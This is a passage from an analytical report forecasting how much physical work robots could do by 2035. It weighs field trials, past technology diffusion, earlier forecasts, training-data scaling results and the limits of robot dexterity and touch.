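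Viewers saw robots drop bags and, early on, send a box down the line the wrong way round. The number of parcels sorted does not show how common such errors were. If the robots were 95 percent accurate, as in the earlier video, they would make mistakes on about 63 of the 1,256 parcels they handled each hour. A sorting centre might need a person to deal with those parcels.

Figure's robots have also worked in a customer's factory. The company says its previous model worked ten-hour shifts at BMW's plant in South Carolina, where it handled more than 90,000 parts in 1,250 hours and helped build about 30,000 cars. That is about one part every 50 seconds. This shows that a humanoid can do a repetitive job on a production line for months, but the totals do not include how often people had to help.

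Few figures show how much human help robots need at work. One comes from Sea Breeze Cleaners, a laundry business where a Weave Robotics robot running a Physical Intelligence model worked autonomously 92 percent of the time in February 2026, according to RoboHorizon's *Physical Intelligence AI Hits 92% Autonomy in Real-World Robot Trials* (2026). If a person controlled the robot for the remaining 8 percent, then in ten hours at half of human speed it would replace five hours of labour and use 48 minutes of help, or 16 percent of the labour replaced. At full human speed the share would be 8 percent. Both shares exceed the 5 percent limit in the model criteria for the ordinary-workplace reading, but a few years of improvement could close the gap.

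The same Physical Intelligence model packed 165 items an hour in a warehouse, using a robot from Ultra Robotics. In a comment published by Physical Intelligence, a customer said that success rates and speed improved noticeably with the new model and that its remote intervention team was less tired. People were still stepping in, so the packing rate alone would overstate the robot's independence.

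Practice on the job can improve reliability. Amin and colleagues at Physical Intelligence trained a model on its own attempts and on corrections from human operators. On some of the hardest tasks, this more than doubled output and roughly halved the failure rate. According to *Pi-star-zero-point-six*, an online summary of the work, the resulting model made espresso from 5:30 a.m. to 11:30 p.m. and succeeded 97 percent of the time with T-shirts and about 90 percent with cardboard boxes. Halving the failure rate would take a robot from 90 percent success to 95, and it would need more than three further halvings to pass 99.5 percent.

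### Three tasks where scores and tests can be compared

Anthropic assigns its levels to whole task descriptions, while trials test robots with particular objects in particular places. The levels in the table are inferences from Anthropic's definitions, not its published ratings. E1 requires a setting built for the robot, and E2 requires a structured human workplace.

| Task | Likely level | Test results | Purpose-built reading |
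|---|---|---|---|
| Picking varied goods in a warehouse | E1 or E2 | Over 99% reliable, at close to human speed, in an area without people | Passes |
| Folding laundry | E1 | 99% of 200,000 towels accepted; 75% success on jeans and similar items | Towels pass, jeans do not |
| Connecting cables | E1 | 99% claimed on a battery line; no attempt inside a PC case | Depends on the cable and where it goes |

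The score matches the tests most closely for warehouse picking. Even there, E2 would be generous if Vulcan were the only evidence, because Amazon keeps people out of the arm's working area.

For laundry, the scores and the robot tests agree on part of the task. Suppose a laundry spends 60 percent of its folding time on towels and sheets and 40 percent on mixed clothes. If robots can reliably fold only the towels and sheets, a judge who rates "fold laundry" as a single task at E1 will credit them with all the folding hours instead of 60 percent.

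The gap could be wider for cables. CATL's result would justify E1 for work on a battery line, where the connectors are always in the same place. Electricians and computer technicians also connect cables, but often behind panels and in non-standard positions. A rule that gives credit for success in at least one setting is more likely to give too much credit than too little, though a judge could still reject a whole task because robots cannot do its hardest version.

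Splitting such tasks by type of object and place, and estimating the hours for each, would correct both overestimates and underestimates. It would probably lower the 74 percent on the purpose-built reading, since many handling tasks include versions that are much harder for robots than others. The 24 percent on the ordinary-workplace reading depends more on vehicles, which have better evidence from regular service. None of the handling results in the table comes from a trial in ten unfamiliar workplaces, which the model criteria require.

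## Base rates from past automation and past forecasts

Forecasters can use base rates, which show how often or how fast something has happened in comparable past cases, to estimate how fast robots will improve by 2035. Tests of today's robots cannot show this. Past growth in what robots can do is mainly relevant to the purpose-built reading, while the time earlier machines took to spread is relevant to the use reading. The track record of earlier forecasts helps forecasters decide how much to trust any predicted date, including one that comes from extending a trend.

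### Two percent of the remaining work each year

Anthropic finds that each year robots have become able to do about 2 percent of the physical work they previously could not do. Any such rate depends on someone deciding in which year a robot could first do each task, such as loading crates onto pallets. The share of physical work robots could do in 1990, for example, is the share of hours spent on tasks dated before 1990. Comparing one year's share with the next gives the rate.

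The dates can only be rough estimates. WirelessWire's *ロボットは、人より安く働けるか* (Nakamura, 2026) points out that Claude sometimes inferred what robots can do from examples of similar work. If the dates were inferred the same way, many could be wrong by several years. Robots were welding car bodies by the 1970s, but that does not establish when a robot could first weld a bracket in an awkward corner. Dating such tasks too early would make recent progress look slower than it was.

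The 2 percent applies to the work that robots still cannot do, so the yearly gain shrinks as robots improve. Arithmetic supports this interpretation. If robots had gained two percentage points of all physical work each year to reach today's 74 percent, they would have been unable to do any physical work 37 years ago, in 1989, when factories had already been using them for more than 25 years. At 2 percent of the remainder, their share 50 years ago would have been about 28 percent. That seems high for machines that sense and act, but it is possible if automated production lines count.

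In 2026, 26.3 percent of physical work is out of reach on the purpose-built reading. After *n* years at the past rate, the share still out of reach is:

26.3 × 0.98ⁿ

After nine years, the share of physical work that robots can't do would fall to 21.9 percent, so they could do about 78 percent in 2035. At the same rate, they would reach 80 percent around 2040. To reach 80 percent by the end of 2035, the share they can't do would have to fall by about 3 percent a year.

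If the question is about ordinary workplaces, robots start from 24 percent at most. The 2 percent trend comes from the looser count, so applying it here is an assumption, but it shows how much further robots have to go to reach 80 percent.

| Yearly rate | Purpose-built share in 2035 | Year it reaches 80% | Ordinary-workplace share in 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 76% | about 2054 | 30% |
| 2% | 78% | 2040 | 37% |
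| 3% | 80% | 2035 | 42% |
| 4% | 82% | 2033 | 47% |
| 14% | 93% | 2028 | 80% |

For robots to do 80 percent of physical work at human level in ordinary workplaces by 2035, the share they cannot do would have to shrink by about 14 percent a year, seven times the past rate of 2 percent. At that pace, the share would halve in less than five years instead of 34.

The main argument for using the trend is that it covers decades in which engineers introduced cameras, cheap computers and machine learning, so it already includes the effects of several advances people considered revolutionary. It is also hard to forecast better than a simple trend. The US government's forecasts of growth in each occupation have usually got the direction right, but Anthropic notes in an earlier study that they added little to a straight-line projection of past data.

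However, an average can hide changes of pace. Patent records suggest that technology for manual work advanced rapidly from 1920 to 1945 and again from 1990, with slower progress in between. Robot foundation models are only a few years old, so they have had little effect on a long average. Robot parts are improving too. Hindustan Times reports that the drone industry has created a market for small, strong electric motors that also suit robot arms and fingers, and that electric cars have done the same for batteries. An increase from 2 to 3 percent a year would therefore not be surprising.

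There is also reason to expect less than 2 percent, because robots have taken over the easier work first and much of what remains is difficult work such as nursing and repair. A constant rate allows for smaller gains each year, but it would still require the hardest fifth of physical work to be as easy to automate as the rest.

The share of physical work robots can do today may matter more to the projection than the rate of progress. Suppose Claude overestimated that share and it is only 64 percent. If robots then learned to do 2 percent of the remaining work each year, they would reach 70 percent in 2035 and 80 percent around 2056. Reaching 80 percent by 2035 would take 6.4 percent a year. Better testing of the tasks Claude judged robots able to do would therefore improve the projection more than better dating would.

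### From the first demonstration to wide use

Self-driving cars are the closest precedent for robots that work outside factories. In March 2004, DARPA, the US military's research agency, offered a million dollars to any team whose vehicle could drive itself along a 142-mile desert course. Fifteen vehicles entered, and the best travelled just over seven miles. Eighteen months later, five vehicles finished a similar course. In 2007, six finished a 60-mile course through mock city streets with other traffic.

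Self-driving cars first completed a desert race in 2005. Google started its self-driving project in 2009, and the project's successor, Waymo, opened a driverless service to the general public in October 2020, 15 years after the race. The service initially covered only part of the Phoenix area.

By November 2026, Waymo's cars were giving more than half a million rides a week, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*. Waymo had found that over more than 270 million driverless miles, its cars were involved in 82 percent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. That is well above human-level safety in the places where the cars operate. But Waymo's miles are still a tiny share of all driving. Americans drive about 3.3 trillion miles a year, or 270 million miles roughly every 45 minutes.

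Robots' abilities can also turn out to be narrower than they looked. Fortune reports that California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways on 11 November 2026, after several had entered a construction closure and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year, though it said there had been no collisions or injuries. A forecaster who had already counted freeway driving among the tasks robots can do would have had to reconsider.

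If robots for kitchens and repair work took as long as self-driving cars did, the skills that first appeared on video in 2025 would reach ordinary workplaces around 2040. They might arrive sooner, because a driving error can kill someone, while a laundry robot can go into service even if it sometimes drops a shirt. But self-driving cars had advantages that household robots lack. The vehicle already existed, roads have standard markings and published rules, and a car mostly has to avoid touching things, whereas a kitchen robot has to handle them all day.

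Farm tractors show how long a machine can take to spread even when it works. John Froelich built one of the first practical petrol tractors in Iowa in 1892. According to the US Census of Agriculture, fewer than 4 percent of American farms had a tractor in 1920, and only about 23 percent had one in 1940. Tractors did not outnumber horses and mules on farms until 1954.

Tractors' limited capability caused part of the delay. Early tractors could plough and drive a threshing machine, but they were too clumsy to weed between rows of growing crops, so a farmer who bought one still had to keep horses. International Harvester's Farmall, introduced in 1924, could do all of these jobs. In *Frictionless Technology Diffusion* (2014), the economists Rodolfo Manuelli and Ananth Seshadri argue that improvements in tractors and changes in farm wages largely explain the pace of adoption. For much of the period,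 using horses and cheap labour made more economic sense than buying a tractor.

The parallel with robots is fairly close. A machine that does 80 percent of a job may save an employer little if a worker has to stay for the rest, and adoption can speed up suddenly once the machine can do that too. If the forecast is about how widely robots are used, this makes it hard to extrapolate from early sales.

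Shipping lines and ports rebuilt the workplace around the machine. Malcom McLean sent the first container ship from Newark to Houston in 1956 with 58 steel boxes on deck. Marc Levinson's *The Box* gives the cost of loading it as about 16 cents a ton, compared with $5.83 for loose cargo. Even with a saving of 97 percent, shipping lines and ports needed well over a decade to build the ships, cranes and yards that made containers normal on the main routes.

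Rotterdam opened the first container terminal with driverless vehicles and automatic stacking cranes in 1993. Container terminals are unusually well suited to robots, since the boxes have standard corners and a fence keeps the public out. Yet the International Transport Forum, an intergovernmental research body, counted only 53 automated terminals in its 2021 report *Container Port Automation*, with about 4 percent of the world's container capacity. It also found that they were generally no more productive than conventional terminals. Robots could therefore move containers by 1993 if working in a purpose-built terminal is enough, but had barely begun to by 2021 if the test is widespread use.

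Some robots have spread much faster. Amazon bought Kiva, a maker of robots that carry shelves around warehouses, in 2012, and announced in 2025 that it had deployed its millionth robot. Amazon had advantages that a restaurant owner who wants a robot to wash pots does not. It owned the robot maker, designed the buildings and had enough work to keep the machines busy.

Tractors, containers and warehouse robots all succeeded, so these examples leave out machines that worked in a demonstration and then disappeared. The true average delay is therefore longer than these cases suggest. Unlike a tractor, however, a robot that has already been sold can receive a new skill through a software update. That could shorten the delay considerably once many capable robots are in service, but it does little to help build and install the first few million.

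Robotics researchers know that a robot with a new skill may still be far from practical use. ChinaTalk's *Robots Still Suck*, an account of a leading robot-learning conference in November 2026, reports real gains over the previous year in hardware, data and test scores, but says a non-expert would find them hard to notice. The year before, one roboticist had told ChinaTalk that solving the "generalized robot brain" would be only about 20 percent of the way to having any effect on the world. That number is a guess, but the history of driverless cars and automated ports makes it believable.

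### Forecasts made before 2016

People have predicted robots that can do most work for as long as industrial robots have existed. In 1965 the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon wrote that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. In 1985, most robots were following fixed paths in car plants.

Household robots have a similar record. A Wall Street analyst told TIME in 1983 that the real market for personal robots was ten years away, and in 2005 South Korea's information minister predicted a robot in every Korean home by 2020. Bhamidipaty and colleagues, who recount both examples, plotted published predictions by the year they were made. They summarise the pattern as robots always being about a decade away, although some of the predictions are not yet due. A question asked in 2026 about 2035 also looks about a decade ahead, which is some reason for caution.

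Collections like this tend to include the most memorable failures, and some experts erred in the other direction. In their 2004 book *The New Division of Labor*, the economists Frank Levy and Richard Murnane used driving as an example of work that computers would struggle with. They argued that a left turn across oncoming traffic involves too many factors for anyone to write down the rules. Six years later, Google revealed that its cars had been driving themselves on Californian roads. Levy and Murnane were right that nobody could write down all the rules, but they did not foresee that engineers would get around the problem with maps, sensors and machine learning.

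The best-known forecast of automation is *The Future of Employment* (2013), in which Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford estimated that 47 percent of US employment was in occupations at high risk of automation. With help from machine-learning researchers at a workshop, they labelled 70 occupations as fully automatable or not. They then fitted a statistical model to predict these labels from nine O\*NET measures of skills that computers found difficult, such as finger dexterity, originality and persuasion. They used the model to estimate the probability that each of 702 occupations could be automated, and counted those at 70 percent or above as high risk.

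Arntz and others, cited in Montobbio and colleagues (2023), later put the figure much lower, at 9 percent, by looking at tasks instead of occupations. Workers with the same job title often do different things, and many people in "automatable" jobs spend part of the day on work that machines cannot do. The public still remembers the larger number, as Nautilus' *Are Humanoid Robots the End of Human Work?* observes.

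Frey and Osborne's forecast is difficult to score. They wrote that the jobs might become automatable in "perhaps a decade or two", that is, between 2023 and 2033, and they did not predict how many jobs would actually be lost. The growth of US employment since 2013 therefore does not prove them wrong. Their probabilities for particular manual jobs are easier to assess. They gave taxi drivers 89 percent, and driverless taxis now carry paying passengers. They gave roofers 90 percent and restaurant cooks 96 percent, but in February 2026 Rivière and Denain still placed cooking simple meals in the earliest stage of research. With seven years left until 2033, the probabilities for work that requires skilled hands look much too high.

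### The researcher surveys

The 2016 survey in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, by Katja Grace and colleagues, is easier to check because it asked for dates on narrower tasks. Its 352 respondents had published at two leading machine-learning conferences. Each date below is the median of their estimates for when they thought AI would have an even chance of being able to do the task.

| Task | Median date | Result by late 2026 |
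|---|---|---|
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a clothing-shop worker | early 2022 | Late: good results on towels and T-shirts, but slower than people and weaker on jeans |
| Assemble any LEGO set with general-purpose robot hardware | late 2024 | Apparently late: robots still struggle with far simpler furniture |
| Write a high-school essay that earns a good grade | 2026 | Early, by about 2023 |
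| Do a truck driver's job | 2027 | Not yet due: driverless freight on some motorway routes |
| Beat the fastest runners over 5 km on two legs | early 2028 | Probably early |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam mathematics competition | about 2050 | Early, by late 2025 |

If the researchers had judged well, about half of the tasks would have arrived after their median dates, so two overdue tasks do not show that they judged badly. Both overdue tasks require hands, while writing and mathematics arrived early, mathematics by about 25 years. Six tasks are too few to establish a rule, but anyone who treats fast progress in AI as evidence about robots has to explain this difference.

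Progress in automation does not divide simply between mental and physical work, because robots' legs have improved faster than their hands. In the Nautilus interview, the Berkeley roboticist Ken Goldberg says that robots can now run a half marathon faster than a human but are nowhere near people in dexterity. Running adds little to the share of physical work robots can do, since relatively few paid jobs depend on it and most physical jobs depend on handling things.

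The truck forecast will probably be too early as well. The company Aurora began hauling freight without a driver between Dallas and Houston in May 2025, but within weeks it put an observer back in the cab at the truck maker's request. Driving between two depots on a familiar motorway is also the part of the job best suited to a machine, and a truck driver must also secure loads, deal with breakdowns and back into crowded yards.

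Later surveys show how unstable such dates are. Grace and colleagues repeated the survey in 2022 and 2023, with 2,778 researchers taking part in the latter. Between those two surveys, the median date for machines outperforming people at every task moved from 2060 to 2047. Little had changed in robotics over that year, but ChatGPT had appeared. The researchers were probably right to update their forecasts for language models, but it is doubtful that ChatGPT justified expecting machines to master physical work such as plumbing 13 years sooner.

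### Forecasts from 2018 to 2023

Rodney Brooks, a co-founder of the company behind the Roomba vacuum cleaner, published a list of dated predictions in 2018 and has scored them every January since. In 2026, he judged that they had held up well but had been a little too optimistic overall, according to the Los Angeles Times article *A leading roboticist punctures the hype about self-driving cars* (2026). One prediction was that, before 2028, no robot would be able to help elderly people with several physical tasks, such as getting out of bed, washing and using the toilet. In January 2026, he wrote that no general-purpose solution was in sight.

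This record is better than most, but a "no earlier than" prediction fails only if the robot arrives early, so a robot that arrives in 2060 would not contradict it. Brooks's scores are good evidence that few robots have arrived surprisingly early, but they cannot show how late the rest will be. Brooks also scores the predictions himself, although the dates have been public from the start.

Brooks notes that "self-driving" originally meant that nobody drove the car, either from inside or remotely, and that companies have since used the phrase more loosely. The same could happen to "robots can do physical work" by 2035 if remote operators become a normal part of the service and people stop mentioning them.

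In 2019, the forecasting firm Oxford Economics predicted that robots could displace up to 20 million manufacturing jobs worldwide by 2030. Its report, *How Robots Change the World*, also suggested that the number of industrial robots could grow from about 2.25 million to 20 million by then. With four years left, the robot count is well behind. The International Federation of Robotics counted 4.66 million in operation at the end of 2024, up 9 percent in a year. At that rate, there would be about 7.8 million in 2030. Reaching 20 million would require growth of more than 27 percent a year from 2024.

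Most of those machines are pre-programmed arms, so the shortfall is weak evidence of what autonomous robots can do. Oxford Economics extrapolated from a period of very fast growth, largely in China, and growth then slowed. A forecaster who extrapolates from humanoid robot sales between 2024 and 2026 would take the same risk with far fewer years of data.

For *The future(s) of unpaid work* (2023), Vili Lehdonvirta and colleagues asked 65 AI experts in Britain and Japan how much of the time people spend on 17 household and care tasks could be automated. The experts' average estimate was 27 percent within five years and 39 percent within ten. The ten-year estimate was highest for grocery shopping, at 59 percent, and lowest for physical childcare, at 21 percent.

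Neither date has arrived. The ten-year forecast is for about 2033, only two years before the end of 2035, and its figure is less than half of 80 percent. That figure also includes some automation that needs no robot, such as ordering groceries online instead of going to the shop. The experts were therefore forecasting considerably less than 80 percent for robots in the home. They answered before the recent progress in robot foundation models, and might give higher numbers now.

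### Promises from the companies

Companies' own dates have fared worst, particularly when they concerned how many robots would be at work.

In 2011, Terry Gou, chairman of the electronics manufacturer Foxconn, said the company would have a million robots within three years. Five years later it had a little over 40,000. Phones are hard for robots to assemble because they contain flexible cables and tiny screws. The products also change every year, so manufacturers have to set up a robot for a new task just as it has paid for itself.

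Waymo announced in 2018 that it would add as many as 20,000 electric Jaguars to its fleet over the first two years of production, enough for about a million trips on a typical day. By November 2026 Waymo, the most successful company in its field, had passed half a million rides a week, which is about 71,000 a day, or 7 percent of the million it had projected. Elon Musk said in April 2019 that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the following year, but Tesla had none on the road in 2020.

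Musk has since made similar promises about Optimus, Tesla's humanoid robot. In 2024, he expected more than a thousand Optimus robots to be working in Tesla's factories by the end of 2025. In January 2026, he told investors that Optimus was still in research and development and was not doing a material amount of factory work.

The start-up 1X said in early 2025 that its home robot Neo would be in at least a few hundred homes by the end of that year, but later moved customer deliveries to 2026. In Cumhuriyet's *Bu robotlardan birinin evinizi temizlemesine izin verir miydiniz?*, a reporter who visited the company found that people were operating Neo during the demonstration and that it still needed help with cupboard handles. Bernt Børnich, 1X's chief executive, uses a Neo at home and said that somebody regularly has to step in. Delivering robots that still need this help would put Neo in homes,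 as 1X promised, without showing that it can do housework on its own.

Companies have reasons to name early dates, since they need to attract investors and engineers. Their dates are therefore better treated as the earliest plausible ones than as the honest median forecast of well-informed people. A standard correction factor would not work, because the size of the error varies. Foxconn and Waymo each fell short by more than 90 percent, but a company that announces a small pilot may well deliver it on time.

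Researchers' forecasts of manual skills deserve more weight, with an allowance for delay. The laundry forecast was for less than six years, but after more than ten, no robot matches a shop worker across ordinary clothes. If a nine-year forecast slipped by the same factor, the skill would arrive in the 2040s. The most recent forecast, however, was too pessimistic. Robots met most of Holson's household challenges in three months instead of the expected year and a half. Holson's challenges required only a single success on video, while the laundry forecast was for a robot with a worker's speed and quality. A forecaster should therefore move dates for a first success earlier and dates for matching a worker later.

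## Whether robots can learn general and reliable manual skill in time

If progress continued at past rates, robots would be able to do only about 37 percent of physical work in 2035 on the ordinary-workplace reading. A forecaster who expects 80 percent has to believe robots that learn from data will improve much faster than earlier machines did. Roboticists disagree about whether enough suitable data exist, whether robots can become dexterous without a human sense of touch, and whether learned skills can become reliable enough for daily work.

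### The gap in training data

The pessimistic case starts from a comparison with language models. *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year “Data Gap”* (Goldberg, 2025) cites an estimate by Kevin Black of Physical Intelligence that a person would need about 100,000 years to read and view the text and images used to train today's large models. Robots need video paired with the commands that moved the robot, which is rarer. In August 2025, the largest reported dataset of this kind held about one year of data, and many people and robots had worked for most of a year to record it. At that rate, collecting as much data for robots as chatbots are trained on would take about 100,000 years.

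Goldberg expects a shorter wait and accepts that data will eventually produce general-purpose robots. The dispute is about timing, because every source of data has a serious weakness.

| Source | What it supplies | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Teleoperation | Video with the robot's exact movements | Volume, since every hour takes skilled labour; usually also touch |
| Ordinary video of people | Great variety, including about 35,000 years of YouTube | Precise movements in three dimensions, forces and robot commands |
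| Cameras and devices that people wear while working | Natural movements at full speed, with hand positions | Usually forces; human hands also move differently from grippers |
| Simulation | Unlimited attempts with exact commands | Accurate contact, friction and bending |
| Robots' own work | Real successes and failures | Variety, since robots get only the jobs they already do fairly well |

Simulation works well for robots that fly, walk or do backflips, which helps explain why robots' legs have improved faster than their hands. Handling objects is harder to simulate because it depends on exactly how edges meet, how much materials deform and how rough their surfaces are. Goldberg notes that an error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass of water.

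Some developers now train the simulator itself on video. *DreamDojo* (2026) used 44,000 hours of first-person human video to train a simulator that predicts what the robot's camera will see next, even with objects that were not in the footage. Developers therefore don't have to specify the physics of every material, but the predicted video can look convincing and still be wrong about whether a glass slips from the gripper.

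Goldberg prefers data from robots already in commercial use. Ambi Robotics, a company he co-founded, has collected 22 years of robot data in four years by sorting more than 100 million parcels. Its machines combine learned skills with conventional engineering, such as planning an arm's path by geometry, because customers would not use a robot that relied on today's learning methods alone. The company then extended the machines from sorting parcels to stacking them. This approach produces useful robots early, but it expands from one task to a similar one, and plumbing is very different from handling parcels.

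### What more data has achieved

The main reply to Goldberg is that people can supply most of the data without a robot. A worker with a head-mounted camera or handheld grippers can record hand movements while doing a normal job. Developers pretrain a model on a broad collection of these recordings, then post-train it on far fewer examples of particular tasks, usually recorded on the robot.

These collections have grown quickly. Generalist's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* described a dataset of 270,000 hours in November 2025, growing by 10,000 hours a week. In August 2026, Dyna Robotics announced DYNA-2, a model pretrained on more than a million hours of human video, or about 170 years of waking life.

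That is still several hundred times less than 100,000 years. If the largest collection grew tenfold every year, it would reach 100,000 years around the end of the decade. If it grew by 10,000 hours a week, getting there would take about 1,700 years. The size of the gap is therefore little help in predicting when robots will have enough data, particularly since nobody knows whether they need as much as language models did.

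Measurements of what extra data achieves are more useful. *EgoScale* (2026) pretrained models on different amounts of human video and tested them on real robots. The newsletter article *A Million Hours of Human Video, Zero Robot Frames* reports similar tests of DYNA-2. *Open-HumanWAM* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) used 50 simulated tabletop tasks for two-armed robots, and *EgoStudy* (Yuan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) used simulated kitchen tasks.

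| Study | Hours of human video | What changed as the hours increased |
|---|---|---|
| *EgoScale* | 1,000 to 20,000 | Real robots got steadily further through their tasks |
| DYNA-2 tests | 1,000 to 1 million | Success on 14 tasks rose from 20% to 53% |
| Ma and colleagues | 100 to 50,000 | Success in altered scenes rose from 21.5% to 42.9% |
| Yuan and colleagues | about 18 to 1,850 | Success rose from 38.3% to 43.8% with one type of model and from 39.6% to 45.4% with another |

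The last result is the weakest. Yuan and colleagues tested each model in only 240 attempts, so a gain of five or six points could easily be due to chance. They also had the least video.

Ma and colleagues' experiment shows most clearly what extra video is good for. They gave every version of their model the same 50 demonstrations of each task in a plain scene. They then tested it both in that scene and in scenes with new backgrounds, lighting, clutter and table heights. The results roughly followed a simple formula:

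success rate = *a* + *b* × log₁₀(hours of video)

Every tenfold increase in video therefore adds the same number of percentage points, *b*. In one design of the model, *b* was about 4 points in the plain scene, 16 when only the background and the table's surface changed, and 10 when everything changed. More video helped mainly with unfamiliar surroundings, which robots must handle in ordinary workplaces.

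Tests on a real robot supported the same conclusion. When Ma and colleagues changed the tablecloth, the lighting or both, a model with no pretraining on human video succeeded in one of 40 attempts, while the pretrained one succeeded in 27. *HumanScale* (2026) tested a pretrained robot on placing a cup on a coaster, sorting fruit and vegetables, and stamping. The robot succeeded 92.5 percent of the time with familiar objects and 90 percent with unfamiliar ones.

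Human video can even be better than robot data. After 1,000 hours of it, Ma and colleagues' model succeeded 25.9 percent of the time in fully altered scenes, compared with 22.4 percent after 5,000 hours of robot recordings. The model also improved even though most of the 50,000 hours were internet videos in which software had only estimated the position of people's wrists. This is evidence against Goldberg's view that video could not help much because software cannot recover precise hand movements from it. Together, these results seriously weaken the claim that robots need as much robot data as chatbots need text.

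### What a scaling curve does not show

A model's success rate may rise steadily with more data and still be far from a useful level. DYNA-2's success rate rose by an average of 11 percentage points for each tenfold increase in video. At that pace, Dyna would need almost four more tenfold increases to reach 95 percent on the same 14 tasks, or between six and seven billion hours of video. More than three million people would have to film themselves full-time for a year to record that much.

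That calculation is too pessimistic if methods improve, because a curve describes only one way of training. Ma and colleagues' model scored 42.9 percent in fully altered scenes with 50,000 hours of video. After they added wrist cameras and doubled the length of post-training, a model with the same pretraining data scored 68.9 percent. Each tenfold increase in video had added roughly eight points, so achieving the same improvement with more video alone would have taken more than a thousand times as much.

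An average can also hide sudden jumps in individual skills. DYNA-2 never turned a key in a lockbox after pretraining on 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 hours of video, but succeeded 90 percent of the time after a million. Other skills that seem out of reach today might appear just as suddenly. However, nobody could have predicted the fourth result from the first three, so these results don't help forecast when a robot will learn to change a wound dressing.

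Some curves do not measure finished work at all. Generalist's formula for GEN-0 predicts a model's error, *L*, from the number of recorded action sequences used in pretraining, *D*:

*L*(*D*) = (*D*c / *D*)^α

Here *D*c and α are constants fitted for each set of tasks, and the error is the difference between the movements the model predicts and those in the recording. If α were 0.1, ten times as much data would cut the error by about a fifth. In *EgoScale*, robots' performance improved as a similar error fell, so the measure is informative. But a robot can make nearly all the right movements and still drop a plate because of a small error at the wrong moment.

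The largest remaining gap is between performance on familiar and unfamiliar tasks. Ma and colleagues built another model from 14,600 hours of robot data and tested it on 20 real tasks without post-training. It succeeded 20 percent of the time, and adding 45,900 hours of human video raised that to 30.5 percent. On the simulated RoboDojo tasks left out of training, none of the 14 models they compared succeeded more than 3.6 percent of the time.

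Robots may not need to do new tasks without training, since the ordinary-workplace reading allows some practice on site. Generalist's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners* reports that the model succeeded an average of 59 percent of the time on ten tasks after a single demonstration lasting 3 to 12 seconds. After brief training on five minutes of examples per task, it succeeded 83 percent of the time. Demonstrations recorded in simulation could also work, although the model had never trained on simulated data. The tasks were short and simple, such as opening a jar or taking money out of a wallet. Most jobs string many such actions together, but learning each one from five minutes of examples would be fast for a new employee.

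The content of the data may matter more than the amount. Generalist found that quality and diversity matter more than volume, and Ma and colleagues' curves were steeper when they added new tasks and places along with more hours. Another million hours of laundry data would therefore do little to help robots learn roofing. Developers will have to record roofers, mechanics and care workers, and permission to film is much harder to get in a hospital than in a warehouse.

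### Hands and touch

Even unlimited video would leave out what people feel through touch. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, Brooks writes that robot companies hope to repeat the successes of speech recognition, image labelling and language models. Those systems all learned from huge datasets, but engineers first put the raw signal into a suitable form. They split sound into frequency bands, arranged pixels so that neighbours stayed together, and divided text into pieces of words. They could do this because people had spent generations working out how to record and transmit sound, pictures and writing. There is no comparable tradition for touch, so Brooks thinks companies that train robots on video are collecting the wrong data.

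Human touch involves a lot of information to record. The hairless skin of a human hand has about 17,000 receptors that respond to light touch, including about 1,000 at the tip of each finger. Some respond to gentle pressure, while others pick up the tiny vibrations of an object starting to slip. Muscles and tendons also sense force. In an experiment that Brooks describes, a woman took seven seconds to pick a match out of a box and light it. After an anaesthetic numbed her fingertips, she dropped and fumbled matches and took about four times as long.

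Brooks concludes that the first profitable use of humanoids with even minimal dexterity is more than ten years away. His company sells wheeled warehouse robots, so he has a commercial interest in doubting humanoids. But the evidence on touch receptors and the match experiment comes from decades of independent research.

One reply is that robot hardware can already do far more than current software can make it do. People operating robots remotely have loaded dishwashers, folded laundry and cooked a steak, using robot hands or grippers much cruder than human hands and with little or no sense of touch. Better control software would therefore be enough for robots to do tasks like these on their own.

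People can also manage with much less touch than usual. People with permanently numb fingers learn to guide their hands by eye, and even the woman with numb fingertips eventually lit the match. Others farm, weld and work in construction with split-hook prostheses, which have two rigid fingers that open and close by a cable. A robot working at a quarter of human speed could still produce 62.5 percent of a worker's daily output by running for 20 hours. That is too little to meet the ordinary-workplace reading, but not hopelessly far off.

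A machine also doesn't need a hand to use a tool. Factories mount screwdrivers directly on machines, which can detect a badly started screw from the force needed to turn it. Generalist's *Towards Machines with a Thousand Hands* extends the idea to learned skills, with one model trained on about 9,000 variations of grippers and tools, including tongs, whisks and powered screwdrivers. When someone swapped the tool in the middle of a task, the model adjusted its movements and continued. Generalist supports this with videos instead of success rates, so the evidence for the model's flexibility is stronger than the evidence for its competence.

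These replies are convincing for work that a robot can see and reach, but much less so for work done by feel, such as plugging in a cable behind a panel, starting a nut deep inside an engine or finding a vein. People who work with numb fingers or a hook still have a human brain, feeling in the rest of the body and years of practice. Their success shows what is possible with a simple gripper, but it doesn't show that current software can do the same.

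Mounting the tool on a machine helps mainly when someone can bring the work to the machine, whereas a plumber has to get under the sink. Flexible materials are a problem even in factories, where people still do most of the assembly of wire harnesses, the bundles of cable inside cars and appliances. The replies therefore leave out much of the work of electricians, plumbers, mechanics and nurses, and probably of hairdressers and tailors too. A company that designs a new factory can replace hidden connectors with ones that a robot can reach, but the ordinary-workplace reading includes old buildings and machines.

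Robot hands are improving. Asian Robotics Review's *Impatient for Results?* describes the Sharpa Wave, a human-sized hand with 22 independent movements and over 1,000 touch sensors in each fingertip. It can detect a force of 0.005 newtons, about the weight of half a gram. That sensor count matches Brooks's figure for human fingertips, but Brooks notes that nobody has yet made jointed fingers strong and durable enough for real industrial use.

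Researchers have also begun to record touch. Brooks describes a device from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that fixes a robot hand to a glove, about ten centimetres from the wearer's hand. The robot's fingers copy the wearer's and record what they touch, while the wearer feels some of the force at the joints. Ma and colleagues mention a model, Being-H0.8, that learns to predict touch as well as images. This work begins the tradition that Brooks says is missing, but there is very little touch data compared with a million hours of video.

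It is also unclear how much finger skill robots can learn from video alone. Yuan and colleagues found that with a hundred times as much human video, errors in wrist position fell by about a fifth on recordings from a real robot, but errors in the position and angle of the fingertips did not consistently fall. This fits Brooks's argument, since video shows where the hand goes but not how hard the fingers press.

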